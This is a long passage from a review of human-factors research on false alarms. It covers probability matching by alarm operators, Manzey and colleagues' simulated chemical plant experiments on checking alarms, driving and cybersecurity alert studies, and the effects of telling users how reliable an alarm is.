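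Breznitz discussed personality only in the eleventh of the fifteen chapters in *Cry Wolf*, after the experiments on pacing, probability, protective behaviour, training and attempts to restore credibility by explaining what went wrong. He preferred to establish the main effects before looking at individual differences, and he thought the effects he had found, which he described as relatively strong and reliable, justified this. He also borrowed the psychologist Richard Lazarus's argument that the more demanding a stressful situation is, the less personality is likely to matter.

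He acknowledged the opposing view that ignoring individual differences can lead to misleading conclusions. An average drop in fear can hide these differences, just as an average response rate can. The missile alert in Hawaii suggests they can be large. According to The Psychologist, anxiety seemed to stay high for days afterwards, particularly among people who had appeared the least anxious before the alert.

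Published attempts to repeat the cancelled-shock experiments, successful or not, are hard to find. Researchers still threaten volunteers with shocks, but Koppold and Gladwin and colleagues did so to study freezing and preparation for action. Most later researchers on false alarms measured how often people responded rather than how afraid they were. Their results support the broader idea that false alarms weaken responses, but they don't test whether a cancelled threat reduces the physical fear response to the next one. The evidence for that still comes mainly from Breznitz.

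## Operator experiments: how response rates follow alarm reliability

Unlike Breznitz's volunteers, someone who works beside an alarm hears it hundreds of times, and some of those alarms are true. If three in four are true, how many alarms does she answer, and how quickly?

The best-known finding comes from James Bliss, who studied alarm response as a doctoral student at the University of Central Florida in the early 1990s. He concluded that most people answer about the same proportion of alarms as they expect to be true. Later researchers have confirmed that people answer fewer alarms when fewer are true, but when they looked at individuals, they found far fewer who match in this way.

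### Bliss's students

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding main task that required hand-eye coordination, and set off alarms while they worked. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Each alarm had one of three levels of urgency, signaled by a green, yellow or red light, from lowest to highest, and a civilian aircraft cockpit sound of matching urgency.

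About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy. Manzey and colleagues, describing these results, add that this group answered every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were, which follows the threshold rule if both kinds of error are equally bad. They also report that Bliss's students tended to respond somewhat more often than the reliability of the alarms would suggest.

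The 90% figure combines not responding to every alarm with matching one's response rate to the alarms' reliability, but a student could do the first without the second. For example, a student who answered 55% of alarms when only 25% were true would not have matched. So the number of true matchers among the 90% depends on how close a student's response rate had to be to the reliability of her alarms to count as matching.

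*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the article, describes an experiment in which the same number of students alternated between two main tasks of different difficulty over three blocks. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task both had statistically significant but modest effects on how often, how fast and how accurately students responded.

The theory would predict an effect of urgency if students took a red light to mean that more was at stake. But an urgent sound is also harder to miss when someone is concentrating on something else, which could change response rates even if students gave no thought to losses. The effect of task difficulty points to a simpler influence, because responding takes more effort when someone is busy, however reliable the alarm has been.

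### Slow answers

Getty and colleagues timed people's responses to warnings instead of counting them. Participants performed a tracking task in the background, with bonuses and penalties that encouraged both accurate tracking and quick reactions to warnings. Dropping the tracking task immediately was worthwhile only if the warning was likely enough to be true.

According to Manzey and colleagues, participants in Getty and colleagues' experiment mostly responded quickly when the PPV was 0.39 or higher and clearly shifted to slow responses at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

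At middle-to-low PPVs, the response times were bimodal, with a fast cluster, a slow cluster and few in between. Their average would describe hardly any actual response. This pattern could arise because some people always react at once while others always finish what they are doing, or because each person sometimes does one and sometimes the other.

Getty and colleagues judged that their participants' strategies were essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer. If so, the threshold in this task lay somewhere between 0.25 and 0.39, and the people who reacted slowly at 0.25 were right to keep tracking. Getty and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and a delay that makes sense in a laboratory game may be dangerous in a cockpit, where the consequences of a late response can be far worse than a lost bonus. The result fits poorly with Bliss's, because matching is suboptimal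 and Getty's participants, who had explicit incentives, seemed to do about as well as they could.

### The chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of reliabilities, including the very low ones common in real systems. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students worked in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. The researchers divided them into five groups, whose alarms had PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

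Each student did two jobs at once. In one, the screen showed how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed, and the student had 15 seconds to work out the difference in her head, type it in and place an order. In the other, containers passed through the quality check, each staying for five seconds. To respond to an alarm, the student clicked a rework button and picked an item from a short menu. She could not look inside the container.

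Participants earned 1.5 points for a correct order. On each container, they gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. Their points determined a bonus of up to €8 on top of a basic payment of €7.

Both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so the response threshold was a PPV of about 0.5. At exactly 0.5, answering and ignoring earn the same on average, but answering also takes clicks and attention away from the arithmetic, so ignoring is slightly better.

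Manzey and colleagues took care to teach the students how reliable the alarm was. After two minutes of practice at each job, every student judged 100 containers as her only task, and a buzzer sounded in her headphones after each error. She then estimated how many hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections the alarm produced in 100 trials. Most estimates were close, with slight errors in the groups at the extremes. The experimenters then showed her the real numbers. The buzzer was off during the two test blocks of 100 containers each, but by then she had learned the alarm's PPV both by experience and from a table, so ignorance of it is unlikely to explain how she responded.

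### Averages that look like matching

The researchers expected most students to match at PPVs from 0.3 to 0.7, as Bliss's students had. At PPVs up to 0.5, the group averages followed the PPV closely, which seemed to support this. In the second block, the students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16% of them. Response rates jumped between 0.5 and 0.7, and the students at 0.7 and 0.9 answered almost every alarm.

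Of the 56 students, 35 were extreme responders, who answered or ignored at least 90% of their alarms. Sixteen of these ignored nearly all their alarms. They were all in the groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, and there were more of them at lower PPVs. The other 19 answered nearly all their alarms. The table shows how both types were distributed across the groups, along with the 21 students who mixed their responses.

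| PPV | Answered at least 90% of alarms | Mixed | Average response rate of those who mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | – |

A group's average response rate can match the PPV even if no individual's does. Suppose ten operators differ in how much they fear missing a real danger, so their response thresholds are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. Each answers every alarm if the PPV is above her threshold and none otherwise.

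| PPV | Operators who always answer | Operators who never answer | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The group average equals the PPV in every row, although each operator responds to either all of the alarms or none. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that the operators were probability matching.

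The chemical plant experiment was more complicated than this example. Its payoffs gave everyone roughly the same threshold, and its students used three different strategies. At a PPV of 0.5, seven people answered 66% of alarms on average, one answered nearly all of them, and the rest answered hardly any. If the group had twelve people, the average response rate was about 47%. That is close to the PPV, even though the seven who answered only some alarms averaged well above it and most of the others were near zero.

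Even the students who mixed their responses were not strictly matching, because in every group they answered a larger share of alarms than the PPV. Manzey and colleagues failed to reject matching only at a PPV of 0.3, but that isn't good evidence that the mixed responders there were matching. They answered 47% of alarms on average, 17 points above the PPV and the widest gap in any group. With only five people, a gap of that size can easily fail a significance test.

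The 35 extreme responders include students whose behavior also roughly fits matching. When 10% of alarms are true, ignoring nearly all of them is extreme responding, but it is also close to matching. The same is true of answering nearly all alarms at a PPV of 0.9, as all ten students in that group did. The two strategies predict clearly different response rates only in the three middle groups, where about half the students were extreme responders and half mixed their responses. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that nearly everyone matches, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone responds at the extremes.

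### Why some students kept answering

In the plant, ignoring unreliable alarms gave the most correct decisions and left more time for arithmetic. Students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less placed more orders than those with reliable alarms.

A student could lose many points by going against this advice. With a PPV of 0.1, the alarm sounds for about 42 of every 100 containers, and 38 of those alarms are false. A student loses 68 points by answering all of them and gains 68 by ignoring them all. That difference of 136 points is more than the roughly 112 points a typical student in the low-PPV groups earned from a whole block of arithmetic. One student in those groups still answered nearly every alarm.

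Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who answered some alarms and ignored others were reluctant to ignore them all, so they compromised between doing well overall and taking alarms seriously. That would explain why they tended to answer too many. This explanation differs from the mental shortcut that Koehler and James proposed for guessing games, in which people turn a probability into a response rate. Unlike a marble in a guessing game, an alarm carries an instruction, and disobeying it nine times out of ten may feel irresponsible even to someone who knows the odds.

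Practice widened the differences between the group averages from the first block to the second. This fits the guessing experiments, in which people moved away from matching as they gained experience, but two blocks of 100 containers are much less practice than an operator gets in a working month.

### Driving with false beeps

In the experiments so far, operators depended heavily on the alarm, but a driver who hears a warning can also look at the road. Song and Wolfe (2026) studied this case in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, using one- to five-second dashcam clips of real traffic.

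In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard that called for an immediate reaction, and 46 young drivers pressed a key to report whether it was on the left or the right. In one block, three quick beeps accompanied 80% of the clips. They came half a second or a quarter of a second before the hazard began, at the same moment, or a tenth of a second after. Every alarm was true, so the PPV was 1, and the hit rate was 0.8.

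The beeps made drivers faster at all of these timings, including the one that came too late to be a warning in the usual sense. With the earliest beep, drivers located the hazard on average 77 milliseconds after it began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and the hazard started together. Accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, and the earliest beep reduced it by only about three percentage points.

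The second experiment introduced false alarms. Half of the clips now contained no hazard, and half of all clips had a beep. For some of the 48 drivers, 80% of the beeps were true, and for the others 50% were. True beeps always came at the moment the hazard began.

This time neither group of drivers found hazards faster or more accurately with a beep than without one, and the two groups did not differ. The response times were about 12 times as likely if the beeps had no effect as if they had one, and the accuracy results about 19 times as likely. On clips without a hazard, drivers answered faster after a false beep, so they were still hearing the beeps.

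Ignoring the beeps made sense for the group with a PPV of 0.5. Half of all clips contained a hazard, so a beep that was right half the time gave drivers no information. At a PPV of 0.8 the beeps were informative, but drivers who were right about 93% of the time had little need for them. Song and Wolfe accept that such high scores may have hidden a benefit that would show up in a harder task or with distracted drivers.

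The false alarms may not be the only reason the benefit disappeared, because the two experiments differed in other ways. In the first, drivers knew that a hazard was coming, so a beep could only mean that it was happening now. In the second, only half the clips had a hazard, and drivers had to decide whether there was one. Song and Wolfe name the lower share of hazardous clips as a likely contributor alongside the false alarms, and their design cannot separate the two effects.

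Earlier driving studies disagree about how much harm false alarms do. Song and Wolfe report that in some simulator studies, drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while in others compliance was similar whatever the number. Still other studies found that drivers braked more quickly with imperfect warnings than with none. One possible reason for the disagreement is that several of the studies that found little harm had eight or fewer false alarms per session, whereas Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20. People may react to the number of false alarms they have heard as well as to the share of alarms that were false. The operator experiments could not show this because they mostly compared groups by PPV over a long run of alarms.

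### Sorting security alerts

Intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious activity on a computer network, have some of the least reliable alarms in regular use. Analysts decide which alarms to investigate, but typically more than 90% are false, and the figure can reach 99%. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) describes the university where he worked as an analyst. Its system raised about 100 alarms and flagged some 10,000 "notable behaviors" a day, and two to four of these were real incidents.

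In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked volunteers, mostly students, to act as junior analysts and decide whether to escalate each of 50 alerts to a senior analyst. The alerts were for "impossible travel", in which someone appears to log in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. An attacker may have stolen the password, or the user may have connected through a VPN that makes them seem to be elsewhere. The volunteers saw details such as the number of failed logins and had a guide to judging them.

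One group's list had 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other's had 7 true and 43 false. The researchers call 50% and 86% the false alarm rates, but these are false alarm ratios (the share of alarms that were false), so the PPVs were 0.5 and 0.14. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the system was or whether their decisions were right.

The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. The share of true alarms that the volunteers escalated did not differ significantly between the groups. The median share was 0.83 with the 50% list and 0.86 with the 86% list, but the mean was higher with the 50% list, at 0.78 against 0.69.

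The groups differed most in precision, the share of escalated alerts that were true. Median precision was 0.80 for the group with the balanced list and 0.33 for the other group. Layman and Roden suggest that seeing more true alarms helps people recognise false ones, or that volunteers who saw few clear threats escalated extra alerts to avoid missing one.

Most of this difference in precision follows from the make-up of the lists. The average scores imply that the volunteers with the balanced list escalated roughly 28% of their false alarms and those with the other list roughly 23%, so the second group was, if anything, slightly better at dismissing them. But its list had 43 false alarms instead of 25, and only 7 true ones, so false alarms made up a larger share of what it escalated. Two groups with identical judgement would have shown a similar gap.

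Response rates can fall with alarm reliability even if trust doesn't. The volunteers escalated about 53% of all alerts at a PPV of 0.5 and about 29% at a PPV of 0.14. People who examine each alert on its merits will escalate fewer when fewer are real, so this drop doesn't require any distrust, although it resembles a cry-wolf effect or probability matching with some over-responding. To tell whether people are discounting an alarm, researchers need either a task in which people can't check the alerts or a separate measure of how often they respond to the true ones.

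The extra time could be a sign of distrust. Layman and Roden cite earlier researchers who thought people slow down when they feel they must verify an unreliable system's output. But false alarms may take longer to judge than true ones, and this group had more of them. Layman and Roden say more analysis is needed to compare the two.

The article describes the assignment to groups as random, but Roden explains in his thesis on the same experiment that he accidentally gave the balanced list to all 20 people from an information-security class. They made up most of that group, so some of its advantage may have come from the class, which weakens the comparison further.

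Roden and Layman also appear to have reclassified five alerts. The thesis counts 25 true and 48 false alarms in the full set, and only two true alarms in the harder list. *Cry Wolf*, their 2020 article named after their software and unconnected with Breznitz's book, counts 30 true and 43 false in a set of the same size. The change matters because, by the thesis's count, the group with more false alarms caught nearly all its true ones and did slightly better than the other group.

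Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In Layman and Roden's own experiment, seven of the 50 alarms were true, so true alarms may not have been rare enough to produce this effect.

### Do most people match?

The better-supported half of Bliss's finding is that people respond less as the PPV falls. His students answered fewer alarms, and Getty's answered more slowly. The workers in the chemical plant answered either fewer alarms or more slowly, depending on how one counts, since most of them either answered nearly everything or gave up on the alarm. The decline is rarely smooth. The change came between PPVs of 0.39 and 0.25 in Getty's task and between 0.7 and 0.5 in the plant, while drivers were no more responsive at 0.8 than at 0.5. Where the drop comes seems to depend on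 how burdensome it is to respond and what other information people have, roughly as the theory of thresholds would suggest.

There is less support for the claim that most individuals match. Bliss found that about nine in ten participants did, but Manzey and colleagues classed only 21 of their 56 students as mixing their responses. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Manzey and colleagues counted anyone who answered at least 90% of alarms as extreme, while Bliss's term "all-or-none" suggests a stricter rule, under which a student who ignored one or two alarms would have counted as a matcher. Manzey's students also had thorough training, feedback and a table of the alarm's performance, and such help tends to reduce matching in guessing games.

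Manzey and colleagues report that Bliss later reviewed a set of his own experiments and found that extreme responding was rare, at 0% to 12% of participants, when people could check whether an alarm was true, but rose to as much as 52% when they couldn't. The review covered only PPVs from 0.5 to 0.75, but within that range it suggests that the proportion of matchers depends on the situation.

Summaries of this research can therefore easily mislead. In one paragraph of their introduction, Layman and Roden write that operators comply with alarms at a rate in line with the alarms' reliability, and that operators who can't confirm an alarm tend to either obey every alarm or ignore every alarm. Both statements can be true if the first describes a group's average and the second describes individual operators.

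The difference has practical consequences. Suppose ten people receive alarms with a PPV of 0.3 and respond to 30% of them on average. If all ten are matching, each answers about three true alarms in ten, and if they respond independently, the chance that nobody answers a given true alarm is about 3%. If three people always answer and seven never do, every alarm is answered. That is good enough in a control room, where only one person needs to respond. But when each person has to protect herself, as when a tornado is approaching a town, the same seven people are unprotected every time, and a forecaster who knows only the 30% average can't tell that they never respond.

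## Experiments that change the cost of responding and the chance to check

In the chemical plant, the students could not look inside a container, so when the red light came on they could only respond to it or ignore it. People who hear alarms can often check first. A nurse can glance at the infant, and a security analyst can read the log. Manzey and colleagues ran three more chemical plant experiments that gave the students a way to check. In two, the cry-wolf effect almost vanished. In the third, where the students had more to do, it partly returned.

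### When a check is worth its cost

As before, responding at once costs C, and ignoring the alarm costs PPV × L on average. Suppose that a check costs K and always gives the right answer. Someone who checks pays K every time, plus C when the alarm turns out to be true, which comes to K + PPV × C. Checking is the cheapest of the three when

K/(L − C) < PPV < 1 − K/C

Below the lower limit it is better to ignore the alarm, and above the upper limit it is better to respond at once. If checking is burdensome enough, the lower limit rises above the upper one and checking is never the best choice.

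In the plant, either kind of error left a student four points worse off than the right decision, so C and L − C were both 4. The check in Experiment 2 took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. In Experiment 1, students with unreliable alarms earned about 112 points from arithmetic in a 13-minute block, so eight seconds were worth a little over one point. On that estimate, students would gain points on average by checking when the PPV was between about 0.3 and 0.7.

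Manzey and colleagues expected much the same from a simpler argument. A person is equally uncertain at a PPV of 0.1, where an alarm is 90% likely to be false, and at a PPV of 0.9, where it is 90% likely to be true. They therefore predicted that checking would peak at 0.5 and fall on either side, with students ignoring nearly all alarms at 0.1 and answering nearly all at 0.9.

### An eight-second check

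Experiment 2 tested 80 new students, 16 at each of the five PPVs. To check a container, a student clicked a button and picked the container from a menu. Two seconds later she saw a coloured image of the heat inside it, which always showed correctly whether the product was bad. She could not do arithmetic until she had finished checking. If she did nothing for five seconds after the alarm, the container went through.

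The prediction held only for the reliable alarms. At a PPV of 0.9, answering at once was the most common response, although only five of the 16 students did so for nearly every alarm in the second block. At every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, students mostly checked. Of the 32 students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. In Experiment 1, where students could not check, 16 people had ignored nearly all of their alarms.

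Students ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, even though those with the least reliable alarms had by then checked dozens of containers that turned out to be good.

Oddly, students with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions about them, getting 98% right at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, compared with 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. At 0.9, a student would have scored 90% by answering every alarm without looking, so students in that group must have let some true alarms pass, perhaps because the five seconds ran out.

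Checking alarms reduced the number of orders students placed. The three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less placed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in Experiment 1, and so lost roughly 21 points. At a PPV of 0.5, checking was still worthwhile, because checking all 53 or so alarms in a block earned about 106 points more than ignoring them. At 0.1, checking all 42 alarms earned only 16 points more, so these students probably lost a little overall. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking". In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey describe the same trade-off for alarm systems in general, where ignoring alarms harms safety and checking all of them reduces productivity.

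### A longer check

Eight seconds may have been too short to deter anyone. In Experiment 3, 60 students had to inspect both the temperature and pressure of a container to be sure about it, which took about 14 seconds.

They checked somewhat less often than the students in Experiment 2, and the drop was more obvious for green lights than for red ones. The pattern across PPVs stayed the same, and checking was still the most common response to alarms at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms, one each at PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

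However, the longer check may not have reduced the students' points much. They placed about 59 orders on average, the same as the students in Experiment 2 placed in their first block. If they made up the lost time, for instance by working faster between checks, then Experiment 3 made checking more tedious without much lowering their scores.

These results agree with Bliss's 2003 review of his own experiments, in which extreme responding was much rarer when people could check an alarm. But the review compared separate studies, which may have differed in other ways, and included no PPVs below 0.5. Manzey and colleagues kept the task nearly constant and went down to a PPV of 0.1. In Experiment 1, 35 of 56 students answered or ignored at least 90% of their alarms. In Experiment 3, eight of 60 answered nearly every alarm without checking and three ignored more than 80%, a total of 11.

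### A third task

In Experiment 4, another 60 students did the arithmetic and container tasks plus a new task, replacing the coolant in the plant's tanks. Each replacement required opening and closing valves in a fixed order, took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. On average, students placed about 50 orders and completed about 12 coolant replacements in the block.

This time the cry-wolf effect returned at the lowest reliability. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.7, students mostly answered at once, whereas students in Experiments 2 and 3 had mostly done so only at 0.9. The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each group.

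| PPV | Experiment 1: no way to check | Experiment 2: 8-second check | Experiment 3: 14-second check | Experiment 4: third task added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ignore | check | check | ignore |
| 0.3 | ignore | check | check | check |
| 0.5 | evenly split | check | check | check |
| 0.7 | answer | check | check | answer |
| 0.9 | answer | answer | answer | answer |

The behavior in the last column is close to what would have earned the most points throughout. Manzey and colleagues think that the heavier workload made the students more rational at the extremes. It also meant that students could lose more points by checking, because the eight seconds spent on a container could now have earned points from the coolant task as well as from the arithmetic. The experiment can't show whether the students weighed that loss or felt too busy to look.

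Bliss and Dunn (2000), in *Behavioural implications of alarm mistrust as a function of task workload*, had already found that doing more tasks at once strengthens the cry-wolf effect when many alarms are false. However, Manzey and colleagues cite two studies of other decision aids, by Biros, Daly and Gunsch and by McBride, Rogers and Fisk, in which busier people complied more with aids that were right 60% to 70% of the time. These findings are compatible if busy people stop checking and rely on what they already think of the device, ignoring one that is usually wrong and following one that is usually right.

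A way to check alarms in a control room may therefore work well on a quiet day but fail during an emergency, when several things go wrong at once and operators don't have eight seconds to spare.

### Why people check alarms that are nearly always false

The most surprising result of Experiment 2 was that students treated two errors differently even though both lost them the same number of points. At a PPV of 0.9, they mostly accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but at a PPV of 0.1 they checked rather than accept a 10% risk of letting a bad one through. This asymmetry persisted in Experiment 3 and, more weakly, in Experiment 4, where students checked more at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7.

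Students would behave this way if they privately thought a miss was worse than its official penalty. In the formula for checking, a more serious miss raises L − C, which lowers the bottom limit and leaves the top limit unchanged. If a student lost a little over one point by checking, she would need to count a miss as nearly three times as bad as its official penalty for checking to be worthwhile at a PPV of 0.1. If she lost only half a point, which is closer to what students actually lost in arithmetic, she would need to count a miss as only slightly worse than its penalty.

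Responses to the green light fit this explanation. In Experiment 2, when the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.93 (seven bad containers in every 100 that the alarm passed), the share of green lights that students checked rose from zero to about 40%. With the extra task in Experiment 4, the same change in NPV raised the share only to about 9%.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that the cover story may have encouraged this, since someone who imagines running a chemical plant may fear a bad batch more than losing two points. They also propose a more general bias, in which people find a mistake more forgivable if they made it by following a device than by ignoring it. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey (2013) tried to separate these two explanations. Their participants did a low-risk monitoring task with an aid that the experimenters called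 an "assistant system". Its cues were 90% correct for one group and 10% correct for the other.

The asymmetry reappeared almost unchanged. People with the 10% system put a lot of effort into checking its cues, and people with the 90% system did not. Günzler and Manzey conclude that the bias does not depend on danger or on calling the device an alarm.

Another possible cause is the design of the plant, in which the alarm sounds more often when most containers are bad. It sounded for about 72 of every 100 containers at a PPV of 0.9, compared with 42 at a PPV of 0.1, so a student who checked every alarm would have interrupted her arithmetic more often at the higher PPV. Each check was worth the same number of points in both groups, but frequent interruptions may be harder to put up with. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same number of alarms.

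### Changing the stakes

If people act on their own sense of how bad a miss is, changing the cover story should change their behaviour even when the points stay the same. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* with 72 students at two Israeli universities. Students saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to say whether it contained a 3. A cue suggested an answer. Students gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and they could give up two points to see the picture for another three seconds.

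Half the students were told that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which used red and green cues. The others were told that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which used two shades of blue. Students in the cancer group looked again more often.

However, that difference came almost entirely from one of the three versions of the cue. When the cue was prone to false alarms (a PPV of 0.6 and an NPV of 0.8), students rechecked most in the cancer group and least in the tissue group. The risk made no difference when the cue was prone to misses or was right 80% of the time either way. Wiczorek and Meyer say the results call for caution. The tissue story may not have felt neutral, because the 3 was still either present or missing, which made the task look like a search.

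Students gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so a second look that was certain to reveal the answer would have been worth giving up two points for whenever the chance of error was above 10%. Every cue was wrong at least 20% of the time. A student relying only on the cue should therefore have looked again every time. It is impossible to say how far these students fell short of the best strategy, because they had also seen the picture and another three seconds did not guarantee the right answer.

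A direct test would increase the penalty for a miss, or the burden of responding, while keeping the alarm the same. Alarm researchers seem to have rarely done this. They have mostly varied reliability and workload, and have usually varied risk by changing the story participants are told. The closest substitute is an experiment with real money and unequal stakes.

Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, gave 207 people at the University of Arkansas $25 each. Participants lost $20 if a randomly drawn ball was black, unless they had paid $5 beforehand for protection. Protection therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of a black ball was above 25%.

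Before deciding, participants received a hint from a cartoon gremlin. The computer picked the gremlin at random from a group of honest gremlins, gremlins that always said "black" and gremlins that always said "white". Participants could see how many of each were in the group, but not which one had given the hint. More gremlins that always said "black" meant more false alarms, and more that always said "white" meant more misses.

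On average, people who had received a hint protected themselves often enough, and they may have done so too often after a "white" hint, when the ball was probably safe. This again suggests a strong dislike of misses, even though the game involved coloured balls rather than a chemical plant or cancer. The results also agree with those of Getty and colleagues, whose participants reacted quickly or slowly roughly as their bonuses and penalties warranted.

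Neither result is evidence against a cry-wolf effect. The participants in Arkansas learned an alarm's accuracy from a picture of gremlins, so they decided without first sitting through a long run of false hints. Averages can also hide some people who protect too much and others who protect too little, as they did in the plant.

Experiment 1 gives a rough estimate of how far people stray from the threshold when they cannot check alarms. At a PPV of 0.1, the best strategy was to ignore every alarm, which was worth 68 points a block. Students answered about 16% of the alarms, or roughly seven out of 42, and lost about 20 of those points as a result. People who issue warnings worry about the opposite error, responding too little.

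### Choosing an alarm

Ugarov and colleagues also asked participants how much they would pay for a hint, and people did worse at this. If the chance of a black ball is 20%, the best choice without a hint is not to buy protection, which costs $4 on average. A perfect hint lets the participant buy protection only when she needs it, at an average cost of $1, so the hint is worth $3. If the hint is also "black" for 20% of white balls, its value falls to $2.20, because she sometimes pays for protection she doesn't need. If it is instead "white" for 20% of black balls, it is worth $2.40.

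Participants' offers were only weakly related to these values. They paid too much for poor hints and too little for good ones. They did not lower their offers enough for the cost of false alarms when black balls were rare, or for the cost of misses when black balls were common. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their skill with probabilities fully explained this. Ugarov and colleagues think many participants didn't distinguish between the two kinds of error at all.

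The first of those mistakes matters more for alarms, because the dangers they detect are usually rare. Someone choosing a detector may accept a high false alarm rate and realise only after installing the device how many false alarms it gives.

### Limits of a cheap response

In the plant, answering an alarm took only a couple of clicks. Manzey and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how readily people comply with reliable alarms, since a real response usually takes much more work. Their checks also always showed whether an alarm was true. A villager who looks out of the window for a tornado learns something, but seeing none does not prove that none is coming. Nobody knows how conclusive a check has to be before people prefer it to ignoring the alarm.

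People may also disable an alarm when responding to it is burdensome. Ugarov and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig where 11 workers died in a blowout in 2010. The rig was running with its general alarm switched off so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

Manzey and colleagues conclude that when nobody can check an alarm, and misses are far worse than false alarms, operators should not have to decide for themselves whether to respond. Airlines already require pilots to respond to every alert from the system that warns of an approaching aircraft, however many earlier alerts were false. When nobody can check and the PPV is above 0.5, Manzey and colleagues see little need for a human in the loop, because people respond to nearly all such alarms anyway and a machine could do the same.

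## Experiments that tell users how reliable the alarm is

An airline can require pilots to respond to every alert, but most designers let operators decide and try to tell them how reliable the alarm is. They can describe the whole system, with a statement such as "60% of these alarms are true", or build a likelihood alarm, which grades each signal, for example as "likely" or "possible".

A single reliability figure for the whole system lets an operator judge whether the PPV is above her response threshold, and so whether to answer every alarm or none. It doesn't help her distinguish true alarms from false ones. A graded signal gives her a reason to answer some alarms and ignore others.

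### Stating the reliability of the whole system

An alarm's detection and false alarm rates can make it sound more reliable than it is, so people need to hear its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alarms that are true. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) simulated an aircraft engine alarm that detected 99% of problems and had a false alarm rate of 5%. Because problems were rare, 82 of the 100 alarms in a half-hour session were false, which made the PPV 18%.

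Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996), in *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity*, had a hundred students respond to alarms while doing a continuous tracking task. Students who knew the system's overall reliability in advance answered more alarms than those who didn't. Students who received information about each alarm's validity as it sounded answered fewer, but more appropriately.

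Answering more alarms is an improvement only if the alarms are worth answering. Telling people in advance how reliable the alarm was may have raised the response rate because people who weren't told assumed it was unreliable after a few false alarms. A stated figure may also make an alarm seem more official.

A stated reliability figure may also distract users from better information. In *Training time estimation to improve alarm reactions*, 56 students practised estimating time intervals over five sessions, because the delay between a sensor's activity and the alarm was a clue to whether the alarm was true. Some only repeated the exercise, some also received feedback, and some received feedback plus a technique for dividing up the interval. The three groups improved by similar amounts and reacted to the alarms about equally well. The students seem to have paid attention mainly to the system's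 advertised reliability.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear. If every group had some training, the comparison shows that no method of training beat the others, but not how much the training helped. Still, people might prefer the advertised figure because using a percentage they have been given takes less concentration than judging a delay.

### Description and experience

People can learn an alarm's reliability from a description or from using the alarm, with different effects. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) had people sort phishing emails from legitimate ones with the help of an imperfect detector. They varied the detector's reliability, whether participants read a description of that reliability, and whether participants received feedback as they worked. Feedback brought people's trust,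 in both ratings and behaviour, closer to the level the detector's reliability warranted. The description affected only their ratings.

So someone who has read that a detector is 90% reliable may say she trusts it more but use it no differently. Studies that measure the effect of disclosure with a questionnaire could therefore overstate how much disclosure changes behavior.

Experience can also mislead people when true alarms are rare, because a long run of false alarms may be due to chance, as with the boy's 5% warnings. Telling people how reliable the alarm is would correct those who had concluded that it was always wrong, if they believed what they were told.

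Suppose a user reads that 60% of alarms are true, but only three of the first ten she gets are. If the statement is accurate, three or fewer true alarms in ten would happen about 5% of the time, so she has some reason to doubt it. How far she should revise her estimate depends on how much she initially trusted the statement. If she gives it as much weight as 20 alarms of her own experience, she should now expect 50% of alarms to be true. If she gives it as much weight as 200, she should expect about 59%.

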